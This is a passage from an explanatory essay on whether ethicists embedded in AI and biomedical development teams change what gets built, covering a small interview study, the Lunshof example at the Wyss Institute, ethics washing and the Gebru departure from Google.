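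The participants recognised some problems in their own work. One who worked on radiation therapy said that the team's data made its model unfair to Black and Asian patients. Another preferred to focus on accuracy and leave ethics aside. Participants suggested checklists, clearer guidelines, more varied data, research ethics boards that understand AI, and bioethicists on development teams. Several found that asking their current ethics boards for guidance left them more confused.

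The study shows that some developers feel they lack ethical support, but a sample of 13 is too small to show how common the feeling is. More than half were graduate students or research assistants, and none worked for a company, where commercial pressure is likely to be stronger. The discussion leader had introduced herself as a bioethicist, which may have made participants more willing to say they wanted one. Fantus and colleagues did not test whether adding a bioethicist changes what a team builds.

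There is little direct evidence that having an ethicist inside a laboratory changes what it designs. The usual example is Jeantine Lunshof, a philosopher who has worked for years in a biological engineering laboratory at Harvard's Wyss Institute. She attends its meetings and helps to draft research protocols. In 2017 she and scientists from the laboratory published a proposal for ethical limits on research with synthetic structures that resemble human embryos. Her work has evidently influenced which questions the scientists ask, and helping with protocols gives her a chance to influence their experiments. But nobody has compared the laboratory's designs with those of a similar laboratory that had no ethicist. The evidence for outside critics is better, since some AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them.

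Auditors can publish their findings, while embedded ethicists usually have to keep the company's secrets. Embedded ethicists may also depend on the company for their salary, write papers with the people they advise, and come to want the project to succeed. A company can point to its ethicist as proof of good conduct while ignoring the ethicist's advice, a practice critics call ethics washing. Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in 2020 showed other ethicists in the industry that criticizing an employer's main product could end with the critic leaving the company. Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team, left after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. She said Google had dismissed her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation.

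It would help if a university or public fund paid the ethicist, and if the contract allowed the ethicist to publish a list of the issues raised, the team's decisions and any remaining disagreements, leaving out trade secrets. Nobody has shown how well such terms would work when a company has a great deal of money at stake. Even with good terms, an ethicist who has spent two years helping to design a product should not declare its risks acceptable, because they would be judging their own work.
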